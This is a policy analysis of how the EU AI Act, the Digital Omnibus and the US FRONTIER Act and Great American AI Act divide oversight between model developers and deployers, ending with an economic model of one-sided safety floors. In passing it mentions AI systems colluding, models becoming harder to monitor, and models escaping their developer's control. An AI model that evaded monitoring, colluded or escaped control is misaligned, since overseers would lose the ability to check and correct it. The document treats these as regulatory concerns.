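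Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if those materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this test, EU authorities will have a firmer basis for ignoring disclaimers than the FDA has so far used against chatbots.

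The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the usual test for models, a threshold of one third of the original training computation.

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold is a third of that, 10²⁵. A recruitment firm retrains the model, which has 100 billion parameters, on a billion word fragments from job applications. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each fragment, which gives 6 × 10²⁰. The threshold is about 17,000 times higher, so the firm does not become a developer. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, it can instead use a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still thousands of times more than its retraining took.

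This threshold spares small firms from duties designed for companies that train frontier models. However, it measures the work that went into a change, which may have little to do with how dangerous the change is. Sun and colleagues worried about a firm that removes a model's safeguards with little work. Such a firm would still be responsible for any high-risk system it sold, but if it only released the altered model, it would probably have none of a developer's duties.

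### How the Digital Omnibus moved the line

The original Act was unclear about who should supervise a product when the same company makes the product and its model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It gave the AI Office power to supervise such products but didn't exclude national authorities, so several regulators could have investigated the same chatbot. *Article 75* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the original wording beside the new.

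On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They would give the AI Office sole authority over these products and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. They would also delay the high-risk rules, which were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline.

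The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the AI Office exclusive authority if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. National authorities still oversee AI in regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

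Including the whole corporate group was wise. Otherwise, an AI company could have tried to change its regulator by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries, much as Wachovia escaped Michigan's mortgage inspectors by moving its lending business within its group. But ownership still determines the regulator. If a developer buys a small firm that uses its model, supervision of that firm's product may move to the EU's central office even though the product has not changed. This matters less than it did for American lenders, because the same rules apply under either regulator.

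When the AI Office supervises an AI system, it can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. The articles on general-purpose models do not give it the power to enter premises. The Office can therefore search a developer's EU offices when investigating its chatbot, but must rely on requests for information and its own tests when investigating only the model.

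The amendments also gave the AI Office new duties to inform national authorities. It must warn a national authority before restricting a system in that country. It must also pass on reports of serious incidents, but only to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and its system harms someone in Greece, only the Irish authority is guaranteed to get the report. It would have been better to require the AI Office to tell both.

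### A recruitment tool that discriminates

Suppose a Dutch firm uses an American company's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and starts selling the tool in January 2028. A Portuguese hotel chain buys it. The tool marks people down for gaps in their employment, so women who took time off to raise children rarely get interviews, and one of them complains.

She can ask the hotel chain to explain what part the tool played in its decision, and she can complain to Portugal's market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act there. Portugal's equality body can also look into the case. Since the Omnibus, it has had to go through the market surveillance authority to request the documents that the Act requires, but it keeps any power it has under other laws to question companies directly.

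Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the procedure for dealing with the tool. If the authority finds that the Dutch firm broke the rules, perhaps by failing to check its data for bias, it can give the firm at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw the tool. The firm must fix it everywhere in the EU. If the firm refuses, Portugal can ban the tool at home and notify the other countries. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the tool as well. If another country objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide.

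A Portuguese decision can eventually take a product off the market in all 27 EU countries, whereas California's suspension of Cruise's permits had no force in Texas. The EU therefore gets much of the benefit of a central regulator here without having to wait for a central regulator to notice the problem.

Faults in the model are harder to deal with. Even if the Dutch firm shows that it followed the rules and that the bias came from the American model, the authority can order it to remove the risk, because Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still pose a risk. If the authority needs more information about the model to finish its investigation, and has made every appropriate effort to get it, Article 75(3) lets it send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Massachusetts and the FDA had no such deadline when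 each was waiting for the other to deal with the New England Compounding Center.

Information may not be enough, however. The AI Office can test a model to check whether its developer has met its own duties or to investigate systemic risks. Those duties don't specifically require a general-purpose model to treat career gaps fairly. The Office could argue that a bias affecting hundreds of recruitment tools is a systemic risk, since the definition includes harm to fundamental rights. But discrimination isn't among the four risks that the code requires developers to assess. If the argument failed, the Dutch firm might fix its own tool by hiding employment dates from the model, but other firms would keep using the same model, and nobody would have clear authority to order the American company to correct it.

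The case would go differently if the American company had built the recruitment tool itself.

| | Tool made by the Dutch firm | Tool made by the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of the toolmaker | National authorities | AI Office |
| Supervisor of the hotel chain | Portuguese authority | Portuguese authority |
| What Portugal can do about the tool | Order a correction within 15 working days, then ban it in Portugal | Ask the AI Office to act and wait up to four months to hear whether it will |
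| How the investigator learns about the model | From the two companies or, failing that, the AI Office | By asking the developer directly |

In the second case, one regulator can examine the tool and the model together, which helps when the fault may lie in either. But Portugal loses the power to act quickly to protect its own residents. A hotel chain could fill every summer job during the four-month wait for a decision on whether to investigate. Letting national authorities briefly suspend a tool while the AI Office decides would have been a reasonable compromise.

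The January 2028 date also matters because, if the firm had first sold the tool before December 2, 2027, most of the high-risk duties would apply only after a significant change to its design. Until then, the firm could keep selling the old version to new customers. This exemption may not last long for software, which most firms update often, but it gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and to be cautious about redesigning afterwards.

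### Agents that combine models and tools

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient, according to Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and that its interface usually makes it an AI system as well.

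Critics mostly accept that the Act covers agents but doubt that it covers them well. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's danger depends on the tools and permissions it has, which can change after the provider has classified it. An assistant that schedules interviews becomes much more consequential if an employer lets it reject applicants. Classification is difficult even for simpler products. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI.

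They also criticise the rules on human oversight. The provider of a high-risk system must make it possible for people to supervise and stop it, but the deployer has no clear duty to implement every measure the provider recommends. Being able to stop an agent is also less useful once it has already acted, for example by emailing rejections to a thousand people.

When an agent contains several models, its makers and regulators may struggle to work out which part caused a failure and which regulator is in charge. Article 75 has no specific rule for an agent that uses its maker's own model to plan and a competitor's model to read applications. The AI Office could claim authority because of the first model, and a national authority could claim it because of the second. The boundary between a model and a system is too unsettled to help them decide.

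Some risks come from interactions between agents rather than from any single agent. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren uses the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, even though none of them had malfunctioned. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and their tools.

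The Act's defenders have a partial answer to this. The Code of Practice requires developers of the riskiest models to test them with tools and as parts of larger systems, and it lists collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk. The firm that builds the coordinating software is normally the provider of a system, so national authorities already have authority over it if the use is high-risk. The Commission is probably right that it doesn't need a new legal category, which might be out of date within a year or two. Its answer to the complaint about information is weaker, because developers can't test every combination of tools that customers will later assemble. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body start by pooling the information regulators already collect under the Act.

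### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office has had its full powers over models since August. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect. The whole Office had about 125 in late 2025, but some of its units promote AI rather than regulate it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone.

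Low pay makes it difficult for the AI Office to hire. Gardhouse and colleagues put its base salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. METR, a private organisation that tests frontier models, pays $200,000 to $340,000. The Omnibus's call for "adequate" resources for the AI Office appears only in its preamble, which doesn't bind the EU to a budget.

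The Office has begun to question model developers. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

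Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers report about their computation and test results. The second request seems more urgent, because California regulators nearly made a mistake by relying on Cruise's account of a crash. A month earlier, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

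National authorities are further behind. The Omnibus cites their late establishment as one reason for delaying the high-risk rules. In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still hadn't designated a national supervisor, which left Danes without a proper route for complaints. Germany's draft law proposed 100 posts for its national body. Some countries are already at work, and at a November meeting, member states compared their experience of market surveillance and of enforcing the Act's bans on certain uses of AI. But it is unclear how many of the 27 have an authority with the staff and legal powers to investigate a complicated complaint, and counting formal appointments wouldn't show this.

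*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and finds that more than half apply the AI Act. Schrepel concludes that differences in enforcement are now a bigger challenge to the single market than differences in national rules. A firm could face a demanding authority in one country and an almost inactive one in the next, though the procedure that lets Portugal's decision spread should limit the damage.

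Technical standards are also late. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the European standards bodies are still developing the rest. Until December 2027, national authorities can enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules but not its main duties for recruitment tools. A woman unfairly rejected by such a tool today would have to rely mostly on discrimination and data protection law.

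## The US bills that separate building a model from using it

Congress has passed nothing like the EU's AI Act, so most American laws written specifically for AI come from the states. California, New York and Illinois require large developers of frontier models to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois also requires outside audits. Other state laws cover particular uses. Colorado's SB 26-189, for example, covers software that helps make important decisions about people.

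The federal government has relied on executive orders and voluntary promises. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order seeking one national standard to replace fifty state ones, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's blog, WLF (2026). An order can direct federal agencies, but it can't override a state law by itself. In June 2026 another order created a voluntary programme for testing some frontier models before release. In September leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary.

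Two bills from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further. Each would give the federal government authority over developers, take some of that authority away from the states and leave the states free to regulate use. But the bills define the boundary between development and use differently.

### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, to collect comments before introducing a bill. The draft would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In exchange, section 121 would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Future of Privacy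 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this provision with the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025, which would have covered a much wider range of state AI laws.

The ban on state laws would last three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the federal duties on transparency and audits would also expire after three years. This is sensible, because the ban wouldn't outlast the federal duties.

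*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed for frontier AI. In Illinois, developers pay their own auditors and the law barely specifies what makes a good audit, so auditors may compete for clients by being lenient. The draft would let federal officials write detailed rules on auditors' independence and revoke their licences. Bullock would still reject the draft as written because of section 121.

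Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* sets out the three definitions that determine what that section covers. A *model* is the set of parameter values, or weights, that define a function learned from training data. It doesn't include the product built around them. *Development* is what a developer does with a model before deploying it, such as setting its training objectives, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. To *deploy* a model is to make it available to be used, copied or combined with other software.

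In the draft, the developer deploys a model by releasing it. A hospital that uses a chatbot would ordinarily be called the deployer, but here its use comes after deployment. For the chatbot that recommended daily methotrexate, development would have ended when the developer licensed the model to the software firm. States could regulate the firm's instructions and drug database, the hospital's procedures and the nurse's duties. The draft expressly preserves state laws on offering or using AI products, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office adds that general laws and common-law remedies would also survive.

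Some activities don't fit these definitions well. If the software firm retrains the model on drug protocols, it changes a model that the developer has already deployed, but it hasn't released its own version. A state rule on that retraining could count as regulating either development or use. If a developer uses a model inside the company and never releases it, "development," read literally, would cover everything the company does with the model. A state then couldn't write special rules for any of it.

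### Pigs, slaughterhouses and state AI laws

Section 121 clearly covers a law that tells developers how to train their models. The dispute is over whether it also covers laws on use that a company can obey only by retraining its model.

Bullock expects courts to apply a functional test, looking at what a law does in practice as well as what it claims to regulate. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no direct precedent. Bullock thinks the phrase is narrower than "relating to", which can displace any state law connected to the subject, but broader than the federal spam email law's "expressly regulates", which depends on the state law's wording.

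Bullock's main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law bars states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned slaughterhouses from butchering pigs that couldn't walk and banned the sale of their meat. (Bullock describes the pigs as inhumanely raised, but a different California law covered those.) The Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law displaced the sales ban too, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that didn't follow it. By the same reasoning, a state might not be able to ban chatbots whose developers hadn't trained them in a particular way.

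The analogy is imperfect because the meat law displaces any additional state requirement within its scope, while section 121 displaces only laws that "specifically" regulate development. Bullock acknowledges that the earlier clauses were broader. The Court also distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for food, since under such a ban no horses arrive at the slaughterhouse. That suggests a state might be safer banning a type of chatbot altogether than requiring a better one. The mifepristone litigation could create a similar incentive.

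Bullock thinks section 121 would almost certainly displace three laws besides the frontier statutes: Colorado's SB 26-189, Texas's TRAIGA, and California's AB 2013, which requires disclosure of training data. Among other things, TRAIGA prohibits developing an AI system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock is less sure about chatbot laws that protect children. He worries most about laws states haven't written yet, because states may need to respond to new dangers during the three years.

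Out of Control, a newsletter, replies that Bullock often writes "AI development" where the draft says "AI model development". Only a few companies train cutting-edge models, but people build hundreds of thousands of AI systems a year, probably millions. State laws often use "developer" for anyone who builds a system, and the draft would treat much of what they call development as happening after deployment. On this reading, section 121 would displace the frontier laws, parts of AB 2013, some California privacy rules and little else. Trahan's office seems to have intended something similar. It listed AB 2013 and part of a California watermarking law as preempted, and the three frontier laws as "federalized", according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

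The newsletter is right that most companies covered by Colorado's law don't train models, but it also says that section 121 might protect some that do. If it does, Colorado could enforce the law against the firm that built a hiring tool but not against the developer of the model inside it, although the developer knows more about the model's faults.

The newsletter's argument about Texas is weaker. It relies on the fact that the state's attorney general can't seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. But once a company released the system, Texas could penalise the company for what it had intended during development, and the company could argue that the penalty regulates development.

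Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects to the division itself. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that only developers can change a model's weights or see its training records. It concludes that states would lose the means to deal with discriminatory hiring tools, chatbots that encourage self-harm and models that imitate artists without consent. States could still ban employers from using AI altogether, but ARI considers that a blunt and unlikely solution.

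ARI overstates how many problems only retraining can fix. A software firm can block many answers about self-harm or hide applicants' names without changing the model's weights, and a firm that downloads an open model can retrain it. ARI's point about evidence is stronger because the developer's records may be the best way to learn why a model treats two groups differently. The draft preserves lawsuits, in which a court can order a company to hand over records. But a lawsuit comes only after someone has been harmed, realized that the model might be responsible and found a lawyer.

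### Would Idaho's chatbot law survive?

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act regulates the "operator", meaning whoever makes a conversational AI service available to the public. It doesn't make a model's developer liable when another company operates a chatbot unlawfully.

| What the operator must provide | How it could comply without retraining the model | What might still require retraining |
|---|---|---|
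| Disclosures to users | Notices on the screen | Nothing |
| A protocol for suicidal thoughts | A filter that spots warning signs and offers a crisis line | Responding well to hints spread over a long conversation |
| Measures to protect minors | Age settings, parental controls and blocked topics | Stopping subtle encouragement that filters miss |
| Account and privacy tools | Changes to the product | Nothing |

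Out of Control argues that section 121 would not affect this law, because the law regulates a service and not a model. The law would probably survive Bullock's functional test too. A slaughterhouse couldn't sell its meat in California without changing how it handled pigs, but an operator in Idaho can comply by adding a filter instead of retraining the model. Even a company that runs a chatbot on its own model can do this, though retraining might be cheaper. DLA Piper also expects laws on companion chatbots to survive.

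ARI would object that leaving Idaho's law in force isn't enough. If a model has learned to agree with whatever a distressed person says, adding a crisis message won't stop it from doing so. Idaho could make the operator responsible for the result, but under the June draft it couldn't require the developer to train the next model differently. The operator could switch to a better model only if one was available and the operator knew which one it was.

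Many filters are themselves trained models. The draft's definition of a model excludes products but sets no minimum size, so training even a small filter counts as development. If a court decided that operators could comply only by training new filters, Idaho's law would be in more danger. That is unlikely because operators can usually buy filters, but limiting section 121 to frontier models would remove the problem.

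Idaho's law would also be easier to challenge if the state amended it to let operators use only models trained on examples of good crisis counselling. That requirement would be very close to the slaughterhouse case, because a rule about use would dictate how developers trained their models.

Suppose that Idaho instead fined operators heavily whenever a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, and let them decide how to prevent it. A court applying the functional test would need to know how well filters worked, so its ruling on the state's powers would depend partly on engineers' testimony. If filters missed many cases, a company could argue that it could comply only by retraining the model. If better filters came out a year later, that argument would be much weaker, even though neither the state law nor the federal one had changed.

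So Bullock is probably right about the test courts would use, and *Out of Control* is probably right about most existing laws on use. Their disagreement matters more for stricter laws that states might pass.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader June proposal. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It groups developers into classes by size, and each larger class has all the duties of the smaller ones plus additional duties.

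| Type of developer | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Have a federally licensed organisation assess whether its safety measures are adequate, with reports at least every six months |

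Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would displace state law only where the act sets its own rules. States couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, getting outside audits of how they manage those risks, or reporting incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

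According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors are targeting the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. This is close to the bargain Bullock called reasonable, in which Congress would displace state rules only in return for strong federal rules on the same subjects.

Idaho's law would be much safer from preemption under this bill, because the law has nothing to do with catastrophic risk and section 9 separately protects state laws on harm to minors. Idaho could probably even require developers to train chatbots differently to protect children. For most laws, courts would look at what risk the law addressed and would no longer have to decide whether a filter was good enough to make retraining unnecessary.

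| | June draft, section 121 | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating the development of any AI model | Those imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| California's law on training data | Displaced at least in part | Probably survives, unless the disclosures concern catastrophic risk |
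| Laws protecting children from chatbots | Survive if they regulate use | Expressly protected |
| Federal deadline for reporting most critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |

### Gaps in the new wording

Section 9's wording on incident reports seems broader than the sponsors intended. Developers would have to tell the federal government about "critical" incidents, such as stolen weights, loss of control or catastrophic harm. But states couldn't require developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill doesn't clearly limit that phrase to catastrophic incidents.

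A state might want developers to report every death linked to a chatbot's advice about medicines. A fatal methotrexate error could count as a safety incident, so section 9 might block the state's rule, even though the error would be far too small to fall under the federal reporting rule. The state could still require the hospital to report the error, but the hospital might not know whether the same error had happened elsewhere. A court might let the state's rule stand by relying on the sponsors' summary, which mentions only catastrophic risk, but adding a few words to the bill would be a better solution.

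The preemption in Section 9 would also start too early. The section has no start date, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have at least a year before federal law required them to publish a safety framework, and California might be unable to enforce its own requirement in the meantime. Congress could avoid repeating the OCC's mistake with mortgages by delaying each part of the preemption until the matching federal duty began. California might argue that its existing duties aren't "new", but the sponsors clearly mean to displace them.

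A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the computation threshold but not lower it. If more efficient training methods made models below the threshold dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to bring them under the federal rules. The states might be able to act before Congress on disclosure and audits, because the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models.

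The bill does more to share information with the states. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and audit reports. They could also sue developers who broke the federal rules, unless the US Attorney General was already suing over the same violations. But developers could redact parts of the audit reports they published and sent to the states, and the bill doesn't require anyone to pass the reports on to the agencies that inspect hospitals or license therapists. Those agencies would have more use for information about ordinary faults, which the reports needn't cover.

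### The power to stop a model

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, an advanced model whose cyberattack abilities had worried officials. According to Bullock, this in effect required Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. The controls were not designed for AI models, and Bullock calls the legal authority potentially questionable. Congress had given officials no proper procedure for dealing with such a danger.

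Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor who found such a risk at a very large developer would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. It could be renewed only after a new finding. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

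Courts could review a final order, but until one was issued they could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order. A mistaken provisional order could therefore keep a model off the market for six weeks, with only the department that issued it able to correct the mistake. That may be acceptable when many lives are in immediate danger, but it gives the Secretary a lot of power over a company the administration dislikes.

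In return, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the act had been in force in June, Anthropic could have asked a court to block the Fable 5 order on that basis. But the government could have replied that its main reason was to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners, not to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Officials can often find more than one reason to restrict a dangerous technology, which weakens the protection.

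The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. It would probably not cover a hospital that had already downloaded an open model and ran it on its own computers, so someone with authority over hospitals would have to get the model switched off. Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a state health department might not learn of an order for weeks.

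It is less clear whether a state could block the release of a dangerous model. Section 9 rules out state schemes that require developers to get safety approval before releasing a model, but none of its three subjects clearly covers a simple ban on releasing models that pose a catastrophic risk. A developer could still argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that such a ban conflicts with a deliberate federal plan. A court might well agree, given how carefully section 8 limits the federal power.

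### Still in committee

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no recorded action since its introduction. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

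The midterm elections may have changed its prospects. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, so Democrats who gained influence in November may demand stronger federal duties or narrower preemption. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

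## An economic model of regulating only one side

The June draft would stop states from regulating how developers build AI models, but would let them regulate the firms that turn models into products. A rule for those firms can affect developers too, because a developer may do less safety work if it expects someone else to do it. Long before this question came up for AI, economists were studying how to divide precautions between people who could each prevent the same accident.

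### Drivers, pedestrians and who pays

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, considers accidents between drivers and pedestrians. Both can reduce the risk by taking care and by making fewer trips. If drivers pay only when they were careless, they drive carefully but too much, because the accidents that still happen cost them nothing. If drivers pay for every accident except those involving a careless pedestrian, they drive the right amount, but pedestrians walk too much. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm makes both sides behave ideally, because each would have to bear the whole loss, and a payment from one to the other can't achieve that.

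*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI, where several companies can often reduce the same harm. A company that bears none of the loss will probably do too little to prevent it. In the methotrexate case, the nurse might be disciplined while the firm that connected the wrong drug database faces no consequences. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a related point about deployers. A hospital that checks its AI carefully also produces tools and knowledge that help other hospitals, but it alone pays for the checks, so it will check too little unless it bears the full loss from mistakes.

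Liability is one way to make companies bear that cost, and rules set in advance are another. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between them: whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each approach costs to run. A lawsuit over the methotrexate error is feasible, since the patient knows about the injury and the hospital can probably pay. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool may never find out why, which is a good reason to require testing beforehand.

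Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) explains why neither liability nor safety regulation is reliable alone. Regulators lack perfect information, while companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages. Using both is generally better.

### The developer moves first

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study what happens when advance rules apply to only one company in the chain. Their model is a game, a mathematical description of players whose best choices depend on one another. The players are a developer, which they call the generalist (G), and a domain specialist (D), such as the software firm that adapted the chatbot for hospitals. The hospital appears only as a buyer.

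1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer decides whether to take part and, if so, brings the model's safety up to β₀.
3. The specialist sees β₀, decides whether to take part, and raises safety to its final level, β₁.
4. The specialist sells the product, and the two share the revenue.

In the simplest version, where safety is all that buyers pay for, the players earn:

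- Developer: U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: U_D = (1−δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁−β₀)²

Here r is what buyers pay for each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. Because the costs are quadratic, each improvement costs more than the last. If either player drops out, both earn nothing.

Suppose r = 2, δ = 0.5 and both costs are 1. The developer then earns β₁ − β₀², and the specialist earns β₁ − (β₁−β₀)². Fixing δ is a simplification, because Laufer and colleagues also let the players bargain over the split before they invest.

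The specialist moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. With no rules, adding an amount x of safety brings the specialist x in revenue and costs it x². The difference is largest when x is 0.5, so the specialist adds 0.5 whatever the developer has done. The developer can predict this, so it expects to earn β₀ + 0.5 − β₀², which is largest when β₀ is also 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each player earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

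Both would do better if each put in 1.0. Final safety would then be 2.0, and each would earn 1.0. But each pays the full cost of its own work and gets only half the revenue from it, so neither has a reason to put in that much. This resembles Shavell's problem, in which neither side bears the whole loss.

### How a floor lowers safety

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9. Since the product already reaches 1.0, the rule looks harmless.

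But the safety rule changes what the developer can count on. If the developer leaves safety anywhere between 0 and 0.4, the specialist has to raise it to exactly 0.9. Investing within that range adds nothing to the developer's revenue, so its best choice is to invest nothing and earn 0.90, more than the 0.75 it would earn by investing 0.5 as before. The specialist then has to supply all the safety itself and earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, barely enough to keep it in the market. The rule therefore lowers final safety from 1.0 to 0.9.

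A floor below 0.75 would have no effect, because the developer would earn less by relying on it than by carrying on as before. Any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 would backfire. The table includes other rules for comparison.

| Rule | Developer leaves safety at | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
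| Specialist must reach 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.59 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 1.59 |
| Developer 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.68 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer then does only enough to stop the specialist from quitting, and the specialist earns nothing. A rule for the developer alone works better here, because the specialist still adds its usual 0.5.

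With floors of 0.5 and 1.1, the developer can't go below 0.5 and gains nothing by going slightly above it. It earns 1.1 − 0.25 = 0.85. The specialist has to add 0.6 to reach 1.1, so it earns 1.1 − 0.36 = 0.74. The total rises from 1.50 to 1.59, although the specialist is slightly worse off than with no rules. Floors of 0.6 and 1.2 leave both better off. Laufer and colleagues describe such rules as a "commitment device". Without them, both companies might want to promise more safety work, but the developer knows that the specialist would have a reason to break its promise once the developer had invested.

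### How often rules would backfire

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. In the full game, each player invests in performance as well as safety, and buyers pay for both. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the specialist, just below the unregulated level of safety, will backfire if the following holds for both players:

c_αβ < min(√(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β / r_α, c_ββ r_α / r_β)

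The terms c_αα and c_ββ are the costs of performance and safety, c_αβ is the extra cost of pursuing both together, and r_α and r_β are what buyers pay for each. If the other four terms equal 1, c_αβ must be below 1. If buyers then value safety half as much as performance, c_αβ must be below 0.5. The condition ensures companies would invest in both without any rules. If they would invest only in performance, safety would start at zero and a floor couldn't lower it.

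Regulation can also backfire when both companies face rules, if the developer's floor is too low. In this game, it never backfires when only the developer faces them.

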